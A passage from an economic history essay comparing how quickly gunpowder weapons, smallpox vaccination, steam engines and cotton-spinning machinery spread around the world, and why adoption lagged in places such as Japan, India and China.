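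In India, Mughal armies developed a long matchlock for accurate shooting, and it remained effective in Indian warfare until the late eighteenth century. The armies had many chances to learn about European weapons, since by one estimate 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were working in India in 1565. But Mughal commanders relied mainly on fast-moving cavalry, and early guns were of limited use against it.

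### Māori muskets

The Māori of New Zealand adopted guns widely without making them. They had no metalworking before Europeans came, so every musket came by ship. In 1807 the Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took a few muskets into battle and lost, because their enemies charged while they were reloading. In 1821 their leader Hongi Hika returned from a trip to England and Sydney with more muskets, usually estimated at 300 to 500, and attacked tribes that had few or none. Those tribes then rushed to get muskets from whalers and traders, trading pigs, potatoes and flax for them. By the mid-1830s most tribes had muskets, less than thirty years after the 1807 battle.

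Chase observes that people in New Zealand and elsewhere learned to use firearms effectively while still depending on outsiders for guns and powder. If someone is willing to sell a weapon, local production is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can come into use. The Māori could buy from a European industry that had spent four centuries making guns cheaper.

### Competition, enemies and peace

Military competition is the obvious reason to adopt guns quickly. A warlord whose rivals had muskets could lose everything, a far greater risk than a ruler took by doing without a printing press. Japan's civil war and the fighting between Māori tribes both fit this explanation.

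Hoffman asks the harder question of why western Europeans kept improving guns when others stopped. He argues that armies learned by fighting and that four conditions had to hold together: frequent war, heavy spending on it, spending on guns and not on older weapons, and easy access to other people's improvements. In his model each unit of military spending is like a random draw from a pool of possible improvements, and both sides can use the best one in the next war. Total spending by two rulers who fight is *Z* = *P*/*C*, where *P* is the value of what they are fighting over and *C* is the sum of their costs of raising each unit of resources. If, for illustration, improvements of every size up to a maximum *a* are equally likely, the best one will on average be:

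$$a\,\frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

One unit of spending yields half the possible improvement, and nine units yield 90% of it. Further spending achieves little unless new knowledge raises *a*. On Hoffman's account, this is why spending on guns, which were new, could bring much more improvement than spending on mounted archers, whose methods were centuries old.

Eighteenth-century India is his best evidence that war alone was not enough to improve weapons. Its states fought constantly with guns and bought freely from European suppliers, but they struggled to collect taxes. Mysore, which eventually had perhaps the best fiscal system in the region, still had no regular tax revenue in 1725. Indian armies adopted new weapons but developed few themselves, the main exception being the war rocket. China had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 1776 it collected about 8 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared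 with 61 in France and 180 in England.

The weak point is *C*, the political cost of raising an army, because nobody can observe it. Hoffman infers it largely from how much tax rulers collected, so it adds little to the simpler point that western European states spent more. His conditions also explain innovation better than adoption. The Māori, for example, had no tax system but still armed themselves within a generation.

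Chase explains differences in gun development mainly by the enemies each region faced. Early muskets were nearly useless on horseback, and infantry could not catch mounted nomads or carry enough food to follow them across the steppe. China, India and much of the Middle East therefore had less reason to develop guns than western Europe and Japan, which faced no nomads. The Ottomans were an intermediate case, with nomads to the east and European armies to the west. Hoffman's figures support this explanation for China, which was at war with foreign enemies 56% of the time between 1500 and 1799, but only 3% if we exclude wars against nomads. Those figures leave out rebels and pirates, against whom Chinese armies did use guns. Guns also worked well against nomads when soldiers fired them from the Great Wall, and by the late seventeenth century some nomads had cannon themselves. Chase accepts that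 nomads cannot explain why gun development stopped in Japan.

Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), attributes China's military record to alternating periods of war and peace. He regards China and Europe as roughly equal in military strength from about 1550 to 1700, when Chinese armies were fighting the Japanese, the Manchus, the Dutch and one another. The peace that followed, which a *Book Review* of his work calls the "Great Qing Peace of 1760 to 1839", left China out of practice when Britain attacked in the Opium War. Chinese forces modernised again after that defeat.

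This fits the timing of China's catching up better than a fixed nomad threat does, and it also fits Japan. But it doesn't explain why China didn't adopt the flintlock when Western European armies did in the late seventeenth century, since China's long peace began only around 1760. Between those dates China's main enemies were nomads, so Chase's argument is most useful for this period. War gave rulers a reason to adopt guns, but how much they kept improving them depended on whom they were fighting and how much they could spend.

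### Fortresses, warships and trained officers

Europeans kept their clearest lead at sea and in siege warfare. In 1568 the sultan of Aceh, in Sumatra, attacked the Portuguese fort at Malacca with more than 15,000 men and 200 cannon. He outnumbered the defenders and their allies by ten to one but gave up after a month. According to Hoffman, he failed because the fort had bastions and his army lacked heavy siege guns and the zigzag trenches that protected European besiegers. The Dutch, who had such guns and could blockade the port, took Malacca in 1641 after five months. By then the Portuguese were improving their forts in Asia mainly because they feared other Europeans.

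The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch from their main fort on Taiwan in 1662, but only after a German deserter showed him how to build European siege works. Four years later his heirs failed to take a smaller Dutch fort on the same island and seemed to have forgotten the method. Chinese armies had little reason to keep using it, since their own techniques worked well enough against the thick walls of Chinese cities.

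A smith could copy a musket by taking it apart and learning one missing technique, but a warship or a siege required many people with different skills, some from civilian trades such as shipbuilding. Assembling these skills was difficult even within Europe. When a Swiss founder agreed to take a new method of boring cannon from France to Spain in the eighteenth century, he insisted on bringing a whole team and on the right to penalise anyone who left. Indian rulers of the same period could obtain good guns but never had enough officers to drill their infantry in European tactics. They hired European officers, but the richer British East India Company hired many of them away.

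## Smallpox vaccination, 1798 to 1980

Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, published his method of smallpox vaccination in 1798. Within seven years doctors were using it in Bombay, Mexico City, Sydney, Lima and Canton, although sailing ships were still the fastest way to cross an ocean. Vaccination didn't need the large skilled teams that made European warships and siege works hard to copy. But smallpox went on killing people until the 1970s, some 170 years after the vaccine had spread around the world.

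### A simple operation

Before vaccination, doctors could prevent smallpox by variolation, which meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox sore in the hope of causing only a mild case. In the 1720s James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, collected reports from British practitioners. In these reports, variolation killed between one patient in 48 and one in 60, while natural smallpox killed one in six, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), the World Health Organization's history of the disease. Variolation also made patients contagious, so it could start an epidemic.

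Jenner used cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, instead. He had noticed that people who had caught cowpox from milking often did not react when he variolated them. In May 1796 he took fluid from a sore on the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into the arm of a boy, James Phipps. Some months later he variolated Phipps, who did not get smallpox. Jenner then passed cowpox from one child to the next, which mattered because infected cows were rare.

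The vaccinator nicked the arm, inserted the fluid, waited eight to ten days for a blister to ripen, and then pricked it to get fluid for the next patient. Anyone who had practised variolation already knew how to do this, and others could learn by watching. *Mr. Ring, on the Diffusion of Vaccination* (1804) reports that a doctor in Laconia, in southern Greece, began charging for vaccinations but soon had no work there because the villagers copied him and spread the practice themselves.

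Telling whether a vaccination had worked took more skill, because some blisters looked right but gave no protection. Kuwata Ryūsai, a prominent early vaccinator in Japan, counted 37 of these false reactions among 1,028 patients (Trambaiolo 2014, *Vaccination and the Politics of Medical Knowledge in Nineteenth-Century Japan*). Less experienced doctors often missed these reactions and sent patients home unprotected.

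### Keeping cowpox alive on the journey

Most countries had to import the vaccine. Europeans knew of cowpox only in England, Holstein and Lombardy, according to *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine* (Duro-Torrijos, 2026). Spanish officials searched Spanish herds for cowpox without success, and in Havana nobody claimed a 400-peso reward for finding an infected Cuban cow.

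Doctors posted vaccine fluid dried on thread or lancets, or sealed between two plates of glass. The glass plates worked well within Spain but failed on the way to Havana. Spanish doctors also tried a patented glass vial from London, but the results were disappointing.

Getting working vaccine to India was harder still. In January 1803 Jean de Carro, a Swiss doctor in Vienna, told Jenner that every ship bound for India had carried vaccine and none of it had worked (*Letter from Dr. De Carro to Dr. Jenner*). De Carro's own vaccine went overland through Constantinople to Baghdad, where a British surgeon used it successfully. A colleague in Basra then vaccinated more children and sent fresh fluid to Bombay by sea. Surgeons there failed thirty or forty times before the vaccine took, in June 1802, on Anna Dusthill, the three-year-old daughter of a servant. Moir and Scott wrote in *Report of the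 Bombay Medical Board, Dated July 2, 1802* that all the vaccine about to be sent from Bombay across India came from her arm.

De Carro wondered whether the smell of tar on ships had ruined the earlier samples. Later samples probably survived because the surgeons in Baghdad and Basra renewed the vaccine in living patients, so no sample had to last the whole journey. Some vaccine did survive long trips, however. *Dr. De Carro, on Vaccination* (1804) describes a packet that took nearly four months to reach Bushire, in Persia. The vaccine on lint still worked, but the vaccine on ivory lancets in the same packet did not. Senders could not predict which samples would survive, so they sent many.

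### Seven years around the world

Vaccination caught on in Britain only around 1800, when samples were already going abroad. The table gives early recorded successful vaccinations, or the arrival of working vaccine where the date of the first vaccination is unclear.

| Place | Date | Years after 1798 | How the vaccine came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Boston, United States | July 1800 | 2 | Thread from England |
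| Puigcerdà, Spain | December 1800 | 2 | Sent from Paris |
| Constantinople | By March 1802 | 4 at most | Sent from Vienna |
| Bombay | June 1802 | 4 | Overland to Basra, then by ship |
| Puerto Rico | November 1803 | 5 | From the United States through St Thomas |
| Mexico City | April 1804 | 6 | From Havana through Veracruz |
| Sydney | 1804 | 6 | A 154-day voyage |
| Manila | April 1805 | 7 | In children from Mexico |
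| Canton | Late 1805 | 7 | From Manila through Macao |
| Lima | October 1805 | 7 | From Buenos Aires |
| Nagasaki | Summer 1849 | 51 | Scabs from Batavia (Jakarta) |

Several of these dates make diffusion look faster than it was, because a first success did not always lead to sustained use. In Constantinople, doctors vaccinated the children of the British ambassador, Lord Elgin, but few Turks wanted the vaccine. The supply died out repeatedly, and in October 1802 Elgin's doctor found none in the city and had to send to Vienna for more.

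Heat caused similar losses in Bengal, where vaccination began in November 1802. John Shoolbred, who ran the service, found that when the temperature rose above 90°F, vaccinations often failed even with fluid taken directly from another patient's arm. *Mr. Shoolbred, on Vaccine Inoculation in Bengal* (Ring, 1805) reports that one station lost its supply in 1803 and two more lost theirs the next year.

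### The Balmis expedition

The Spanish government kept the vaccine alive throughout the voyage by passing it from child to child. On 30 November 1803 the surgeon Francisco Xavier de Balmis sailed from Corunna with 22 children, mostly from orphanages, who had never had smallpox. He vaccinated two at a time, in case one vaccination failed, and used their blisters to infect the next pair. The journey to Puerto Rico took 71 days, including a stop in the Canary Islands. At eight to ten days a pair, the journey would have used seven to nine of his eleven pairs.

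When Balmis arrived in Puerto Rico, he found that a local surgeon, Francisco Oller, had received working vaccine two days before the expedition left Spain and had since vaccinated more than 1,500 people. Balmis declared Oller's vaccinations ineffective. He may have been right, since false reactions were common, but he also had an obvious interest in saying so. *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America* (Pérez Pérez and Vallejo, 2023) shows that he or his deputies found the vaccine already in use in Cuba, Veracruz, Mexico City, Guatemala, Lima and Chile. It had reached Havana in the arms of a boy and two maids, whose employer had vaccinated them the day before leaving Puerto Rico.

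Pérez Pérez and Vallejo also credit a naval surgeon, Cristóbal Regidor, with introducing vaccination to the Philippines before Balmis, but their own narrative doesn't support this. It has Regidor helping Balmis while Balmis was ill with dysentery. The expedition's clearest first seems to be carrying the vaccine across the Pacific. Balmis left Acapulco in February 1805 with 24 or 26 Mexican children, depending on the account, and reached Manila 68 days later. He then took the vaccine to Macao and Canton. According to the Spanish government's account, English ships had repeatedly brought samples to China, but the samples were dead when they arrived. Ring reprinted that account for British readers in *Mr. Ring's Case of Angina Pectoris* (1807).

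In the Americas, the expedition probably did more to keep vaccination going than to introduce it. Balmis and his deputy, José Salvany, set up boards in the main cities to maintain the vaccine supply and continue vaccinating. By March 1805, Salvany's party had vaccinated more than 56,000 people in what is now Colombia. Salvany died in Bolivia in 1810 while trying to reach Buenos Aires.

The children who carried the vaccine had no say in it. Orphans were convenient because they had no parents to refuse, and on one leg of the voyage Balmis used three enslaved girls from Cuba. He left the boys from Corunna in Mexico. Juan Antonio Melón, a Spanish editor who objected to the plan in 1803, warned that a child might fall ill or die, but his concern was that this would break the chain of vaccinations. The practice extended well beyond Balmis's expedition. *Instruments and agents of control* describes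 young slaves carrying the vaccine to the Río de la Plata, though Pérez Pérez and Vallejo say it arrived there between glass plates, on a slave ship.

### Why Japan waited until 1849

Japanese smiths had copied Portuguese muskets within about two years, but Japanese doctors waited 46 years between hearing of vaccination and getting a vaccine that worked. Smallpox was still killing about a fifth of all children born in Japan in the mid-nineteenth century, according to Jannetta's *The Vaccinators*.

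News of vaccination had reached Japan by 1803, when a Dutch trader described it to an interpreter in Nagasaki. The same interpreter later translated a Russian pamphlet on it, and a Chinese treatise of 1817 reached Japan within a few years of publication. Live vaccine was harder to get. Japan's rulers let only Dutch and Chinese merchants trade at Nagasaki, so doctors depended on a few ships a year. Jan Cock Blomhoff, who took charge of the Dutch trading post in 1817, ordered cowpox fluid from Batavia, but it spoiled on the way, according to Indiana University Libraries' *The Netherlands and Japan*. Japan also lost a teacher of vaccination in 1829, when the government expelled the German doctor Philipp Franz von Siebold after finding Japanese maps in his possession.

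In the 1840s Japanese doctors suggested sending scabs instead of fluid. They knew from variolation that smallpox scabs stayed infectious longer than fluid, and thought cowpox scabs might too. In August 1849 scabs from Batavia finally produced a successful vaccination, of Kensaburo Narabayashi, a doctor's young son (Indiana University Libraries' *Japan*). De Carro had already reported in February 1804 that an Edinburgh surgeon named Bryce had made vaccine from powdered scabs. If anyone had acted on this in Nagasaki, Japan might have had the vaccine decades earlier.

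A chain of children might also have carried the vaccine from Batavia to Nagasaki. The Dutch had brought it to Batavia that way, and Nagasaki was much closer to Batavia than Manila was to Acapulco. Thompson (2012), in *Ann Jannetta, The Vaccinators*, asks why nobody tried it, and there seems to be no good answer.

Japanese doctors took live vaccine to all the country's major regions within six months of obtaining it, but many of their colleagues remained unconvinced. Doctors trained in Chinese medicine generally thought that smallpox expelled a poison present from birth, and they doubted that a few blisters on the arm could expel enough of it. One compared vaccination to pricking a cuttlefish's tentacles to get the ink out. As late as 1861, a supporter of vaccination complained that seven people in ten had doubts, though Trambaiolo warns against treating such remarks as statistics. There were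 also practical reasons for doubt. Even after a Dutch doctor replaced Nagasaki's weakened stock with fresh vaccine from China in 1858, about a third of the vaccinations failed.

### From arrival to coverage

According to *Eradicating smallpox* (Bennett, 2021), vaccinators had reached several million people by 1815, half of them outside Europe. That was probably less than 1% of the world's population of about a billion. Bengal, a province of tens of millions, recorded just over 11,000 vaccinations in the first year of vaccination there. Much of Africa relied on variolation throughout the nineteenth century, and eradication workers still found people practising it there in the twentieth.

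Vaccinators also faced competition from variolators. Shoolbred complained that Brahmins who earned a living from variolation were turning families against the vaccine, and he accused them of forging a Sanskrit text to claim that they had invented vaccination. Trambaiolo, citing later research, attributes forgeries of this kind to British officials, who hoped that an ancient Indian origin would make vaccination more acceptable. Ceylon made faster progress because the government already employed variolators and moved them to vaccination, as one writer explained in *Book Reviews*.

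In Europe, vaccination's early success made parents careless about having their children vaccinated. Jenner had promised lifelong protection, and he resisted repeat vaccination until he died in 1823. Governments began to require vaccination. Denmark soon demanded a vaccination certificate for school, public employment and marriage. In Britain, serious outbreaks in the 1830s pushed the government into paying for vaccination, and in 1853 it made infant vaccination compulsory.

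Opponents of compulsory vaccination in Britain objected to the state fining parents over a medical decision, and tens of thousands marched against it in Leicester in 1885. Some of their medical fears were justified, since arm-to-arm vaccination could pass on syphilis, hepatitis and tuberculosis, as *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples* notes. In 1898 Parliament let parents claim exemption on grounds of conscience and banned the arm-to-arm method.

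By then vaccinators had a safer source of vaccine, calf lymph, which producers grew on the skin of calves. It gave them far more vaccine and removed the need to pass it along a chain of children. Italian vaccinators knew of the method by 1805, but it became widely known only after a medical conference in Lyon in 1864, according to Brewminate's *A History of the Smallpox Vaccine since the 16th Century*. This improvement took far longer to spread than the original vaccine had.

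In the early 1950s calf lymph still spoiled in the heat, as vaccine had on ships to India 150 years earlier. Leslie Collier, at the Lister Institute in London, then developed a way to mass-produce freeze-dried vaccine that stayed potent for months in tropical temperatures. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin, of the American drug company Wyeth, designed the bifurcated needle, a short piece of steel with two prongs that hold a single drop of vaccine. Vaccinators could learn to use it within minutes, and it allowed the same supply to vaccinate about four times as many people.

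The World Health Organization began its intensified eradication programme in 1967, when countries reported about 132,000 cases (Fenner and colleagues). The real number was probably more than ten million. The original aim was to vaccinate everyone, but between 1967 and 1969 staff switched to searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating their contacts (Lane). This worked because smallpox caused an unmistakable rash and took 10 to 14 days to pass from one group of patients to the next, which gave vaccinators time to reach people before the disease did.

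Eradication therefore took so long partly because people had to find a better way to use the vaccine and create an international body to organise the work. Eradication is also a very demanding measure of success. Vaccination had eliminated smallpox from some places within a few years of its arrival, while millions elsewhere were still dying of it in the middle of the twentieth century.

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch smallpox naturally in October 1977. A laboratory outbreak in Birmingham killed one woman the following year, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

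## Steam engines and cotton-spinning machinery, 1712 to 1914

To vaccinate someone, a doctor needed only a lancet and a fresh blister. Steam engines and cotton mills were expensive, and nobody had reason to build one unless it would earn back its cost. Both still reached other countries quickly. Central Europe had a steam engine about ten years after Newcomen's first, and France had a modern spinning mill seven years after Britain. Yet in 1911, 140 years after that first British mill, Britain still had 40% of the world's factory cotton spindles, as Clark (1987) reports in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*

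### Newcomen's and Watt's engines

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, designed his engine to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which tilted a beam and lifted the pump rod at the other end. The usual starting date is 1712, when Newcomen built an engine at a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, think it highly likely that a tin mine in Cornwall had one in 1710.

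The engine was reliable but burned a lot of coal, because the cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. His first successful full-size engine dates from 1775. In the 1780s Watt and others found ways to turn the piston's up-and-down stroke into steady rotary motion, so an engine could drive factory machinery directly.

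The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey compiled a list of the steam engines built in Britain during the eighteenth century. The updated version that Nuvolari and colleagues use has 2,279 engines, some of which had worn out by 1800. The list may count an engine twice if its owner moved it, and it probably misses some small ones. Builders put up about four engines a year until 1733, 11 a year from 1734 to 1774, and 42 a year from 1775 to 1800, counting only Newcomen's and Watt's types in the last period. The early pace was slow partly because the owners of the patent, which expired in 1733, charged royalties of up to £350 a year. Parts were also hard to get, and even in the early 1780s only four British ironworks could cast the cylinders.

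Nuvolari and colleagues fitted S-curves to the number of engines in each county. On average, Newcomen engines took 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of their estimated ceiling, and Watt engines took 18. Part of this difference is probably real. Watt's engine used less coal, and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, sold it all over the country, with printed instructions for distant customers. But the data stop in 1800, only 25 years after Watt's first success, so the curves for his engines were likely to be steep. Some of the estimates are also implausible, such as the ceiling of 564 Newcomen engines for Cumberland, where 23 had been built by 1800.

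Engineers took Newcomen's design abroad early. Isaac Potter, an Englishman, had an engine working at Nová Baňa, a mining town in what is now Slovakia, in 1722. Mårten Triewald, a Swede who had worked on engines in north-east England, built one at the Dannemora iron mine later that decade, but it was not very successful. Josiah Hornblower, whose father built engines in Cornwall, started one at a New Jersey copper mine in 1755. But in 1800 Britain still had far more engines than any other country.

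### Why an engine paid in some places and not in others

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that Britain developed steam power because it had high wages, cheap coal and plenty of skilled engineers. A steam engine replaces labour with coal, so it is most valuable where labour is expensive and coal is cheap.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that draining a mine with horses and drivers costs *W* a year. An engine that does the same work costs *F* a year in interest, repairs and attendants, and burns *q* tons of coal. The engine is cheaper as long as a ton of coal costs less than:

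$$p^* = \frac{W - F}{q}$$

Let *F* be £150. The table gives the highest coal price at which each engine pays, in shillings per ton (20 shillings made a pound).

| Engine | Coal burned per year | Where horses and drivers cost £600 | Where they cost £300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 600 tons | 15s | 5s |
| Watt | 200 tons | 45s | 15s |
| Later, more efficient engine | 100 tons | 90s | 30s |

At a British coal mine where coal costs 5 shillings a ton and horses and drivers cost £600 a year, a Newcomen engine costs half as much as the horses and drivers, £300 a year in all. In a country where coal costs 20 shillings a ton and horses and drivers cost £300 a year, the same engine would cost £750 a year, so the mine owner should keep the horses. Watt's engine would cost £350 there, still slightly more than the horses and drivers. An engine that burns 100 tons of coal a year would cost £250, which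 makes switching worthwhile.

Evidence from British counties supports the part of Allen's argument about coal. For 1775 to 1800, Nuvolari and colleagues found that each extra shilling per ton in the price of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer new Newcomen engines in a county. The price had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines, which also sold in the south-east, where coal was expensive and Newcomen engines were rare. A cruder comparison, which divides all 84 counties into those with cheap and expensive coal, shows about six fewer Newcomen engines and four fewer Watt engines where coal was expensive. Nuvolari and colleagues did not include wages, so their results do not test that part of Allen's argument.

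During the nineteenth century engineers got more work out of each ton of coal, mainly by using steam at higher pressure. Lower installation costs could also make an engine worthwhile. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine of around 1800 burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, but it was compact and cheaper to install. In the formula above, it had a higher *q* but a lower *F*.

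By 1910 expensive coal was no longer much of a barrier, at least for cotton mills. Coal made up only 3.4% of the cost of turning cotton into cloth in Britain. Mexican mills paid four times as much per ton as English ones, but their wages were so low that, on paper, they should still have been able to make cloth slightly more cheaply. Nuvolari and colleagues cite estimates that even in Britain, steam added only modestly to productivity growth until at least the 1830s, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine.

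### What the spinning machines did

To spin cotton, a worker draws out a loose rope of fibres until it is thin, and twists it so that it holds together. A person at a spinning wheel could make one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, let one person spin several threads at once by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which he patented in 1769, drew out the fibres between pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, and so replaced the spinner's manual skill. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of the jenny and the water frame and made finer thread. The average mule had 440 spindles in 1833 and 1,080 in 1910, with no more workers per machine.

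Arkwright needed a clockmaker, John Kay, who spent five years working on the water frame's gears and materials, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*. Anyone copying the machine therefore needed people who could do similarly precise work, as well as a reason to save labour. The spinning jenny was cheap and simple, but Indian spinners, whose wages were very low, largely ignored it.

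### The British export and emigration bans

The British government tried to keep both the machines and the people who could build them from leaving the country. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 2012) describes how the Board of Trade did much of the coordinating. Present-day controls on AI chips have a similar aim.

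It was hard to stop skilled workers from leaving Britain. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill that used Arkwright's machines, sailed to the United States in 1789. Within about a year he had rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island, with money from the merchant Moses Brown. According to a Macmillan history textbook, thousands of British mechanics disguised themselves as labourers to cross too, and at least 300 were working around Philadelphia by 1812. About 2,000 British artisans had moved to continental Europe by 1825.

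Clark collected dates for the first modern spinning mills abroad. Britain's own first mill dates from 1771.

| Place | First modern spinning mill | Years after Britain |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1778 | 7 |
| Ruhr | 1784 | 13 |
| United States | 1790–91 | About 20 |
| Russia | 1793 | 22 |
| Switzerland | 1794 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 1795 | 24 |
| Belgium and Saxony | 1799 | 28 |
| India (Calcutta) | 1817 | 46 |

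All these mills opened while the bans were in force. In 1833, ten years before machinery exports became legal, several leading cotton manufacturers from Alsace, in eastern France, toured English factories. They thought Alsace matched England in everything except the fineness of its best yarn.

Britain's bans on exporting machinery hindered trade. In an 1826 debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *exportation of machinery*, a member of the House of Commons described orders worth £20,000 that British machine-makers could not fill. He said skilled men were leaving every day to build abroad the machines they could not export. He wanted Parliament to repeal the ban, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the ban plausibly encouraged machine-makers to leave.

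For countries that already had good metalworkers, such as France and the United States, the bans probably delayed adoption by a few years and made it somewhat more expensive. They could have mattered more in places that had to buy a complete mill, but even there they explain only part of the delay. A British firm shipped a complete steam-powered mill to Calcutta in 1817, and Bombay's first mill came eleven years after the machinery ban ended. One estimate puts the average adoption lag for spindles across countries at 117 years, so they typically arrived in the late nineteenth century, decades after the ban ended.

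### Bombay and Osaka

After 1843 anyone with enough money could order a complete mill from Lancashire. Cowasji Davar, a Parsi merchant, founded Bombay's first mill in 1854. The early Indian mills were British in every detail of design and equipment, down to the stones under the machines. Many of the people who ran them were also British, including 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers and 77 of the 190 engineers and heads of department in 1895.

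Japan's first mill opened at Kagoshima in 1867, but later owners mostly followed the example of the Osaka Cotton Spinning Company, which began production in 1883. Its engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had learned the trade by working in a Lancashire mill. The company ran its machines day and night, as did other Japanese firms. By about 1910 Japanese mills were running for some 6,500 hours a year, compared with 3,700 in India and 2,800 in England. Night shifts made sense because a mill cost nearly twice as much to build in Japan as in England, and longer hours spread that cost over more yarn.

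Bombay and Osaka had the machines decades before India and Japan began making their own. British manufacturers readily supplied both cities.

### The same machines with far more workers

Clark used US government reports from around 1910 to compare cotton mills across the world. Most mills outside North America had machines from the same Lancashire firms or close equivalents, but the number of workers per machine varied widely. By his estimate, one New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers, or nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China.

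His main measure is the number of machines each worker looked after, counting each spindle as a small fraction of a loom. The last two columns of the table give the estimated cost of turning cotton into cloth, relative to the cost in England.

| Place | Weekly wage | Looms or equivalent per worker | Cost from wages and prices alone | Cost after allowing for workers per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
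| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Mexico | $2.60 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Based on wages and prices alone, Chinese mills should have made cloth for about half what it cost in England. Once Clark allowed for the extra workers in Chinese and Japanese mills, China's cost advantage fell to a quarter and Japan's disappeared. This helps explain how Britain could pay such high wages and still account for 81% of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911.

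The New England figure is somewhat inflated because American mills had automatic looms and few others did. When Clark held the mix of machines constant, the gap between New England and China was still about 4.5:1, down from about 6:1.

An economist's first guess would be that mills hired more people because people were cheap. Clark's answer is that extra workers are worth hiring only if they save something else, most obviously by getting more output from each machine. Suppose they raise it by a fraction *u*. Then the largest number of extra workers that could pay for themselves, for every worker that a British mill would use, is:

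$$u\left(1 + z\,\frac{w_B}{w}\right)$$

Here *w*<sub>B</sub> is the British wage, *w* is the local wage, and *z* is the ratio of a British mill's interest payments on machinery to its labour costs, about 0.23. A 15% gain in output per machine would have justified 0.47 extra workers in Chinese mills for every British one, but they had 3.25 extra. There is also no sign that they got more from their machines in 1910, when their output per spindle was about a fifth lower than Britain's.

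Clark also rejected several other explanations. One was poor cotton, which breaks more often and needs more people to mend it. An Indian mill that spun good Egyptian and American cotton still gave each worker only 300 spindles, less than a quarter of the American number. Inexperience does not explain much either. Mills in the American South hired farming families who had never seen a factory, and their workers tended more machines than England's did.

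Migrants provide the best evidence that the cause lay in the place and not in the people. More than a quarter of the workers in the northern United States' cotton mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian. Mills in their home countries used three to six times as many workers per machine as mills in New England. Clark accepted that the most energetic people may have emigrated, but thought this could not explain such a large gap. He attributed the gap to local culture, a label for whatever remained after he had ruled out everything else, and conceded that his sources could not show exactly what it consisted of.

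### The dispute over Clark's explanation

Workers in several countries refused to take on more machines. In the 1920s a visitor to a Bombay mill watched two spinning frames for three minutes without seeing a thread break, but the workers would not look after more than one side of a frame each. They told him it would be unfair to take on more when so many others had no job. In 1928 Bombay's mill owners tried to increase the number of machines per worker, and a huge strike followed.

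Pseudoerasmus (2017), in *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence*, an essay on an economic history blog, attributes the later gap between Indian and Japanese mills mainly to this kind of resistance. Mills in the two countries had similar wages and productivity around 1900. By the 1930s Japan had overtaken Britain as the world's largest textile exporter, while Indian mills relied on tariffs for protection. On this account, Japanese owners broke strikes and unions and reorganised work as they liked, which Indian owners were unable to do.

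Gupta (2011), in *Wages, unions, and labour productivity*, disagrees, arguing that Indian wages were low because farming had more workers than it needed, and that cheap labour allowed badly run mills to survive. In an earlier version, *Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity*, she reported that the unionised mills of Bombay and Ahmedabad had fewer workers per machine than mills in regions without unions. This is evidence against blaming the unions, though Bombay and Ahmedabad were also the main centres of the industry and may have been more efficient for other reasons.

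*Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills* suggests that Indian workers may have been too poorly fed to work harder. Male Indian factory workers weighed only 105 pounds on average in 1908, against 132 for British artisans in 1878. Clark had considered this explanation, but he thought that few mill jobs required strength. If food had been the problem, owners could have fed their workers cheaply and made large gains.

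The most recent test favours Clark over Gupta on management. Nagar (2026), in *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton*, compares Britain and India between 1860 and 1940 in cotton and in jute, the coarse fibre used for sacks. Calcutta's jute mills beat their rivals in Dundee, but Bombay's cotton mills could not beat Lancashire's. Nagar finds that differences in workers per machine account for most of the productivity gap in cotton. He rules out bad management as the reason Indian owners did not cut staff. Doing so would have brought large profits for decades, and in an industry that anyone could enter, some competent owner should have done it.

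That is a good argument against incompetence, but it does not explain why workers tended so few machines. Nagar assumes, as Clark did, that the number of machines per worker reflects how hard people worked. The Bombay workers' own explanation suggests they feared unemployment, which fits Gupta's account of surplus labour at least as well as it fits a cultural preference for easier work. Japan's rise is also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on fixed culture, since in 1910 its mills used almost as many workers per machine as India's.

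### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan's industrialisation went well beyond cotton. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of its exports until 1883, and about 60% from the mid-1890s onwards. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025) that the shift came when it did because Japanese people could by then read about Western technology in their own language.

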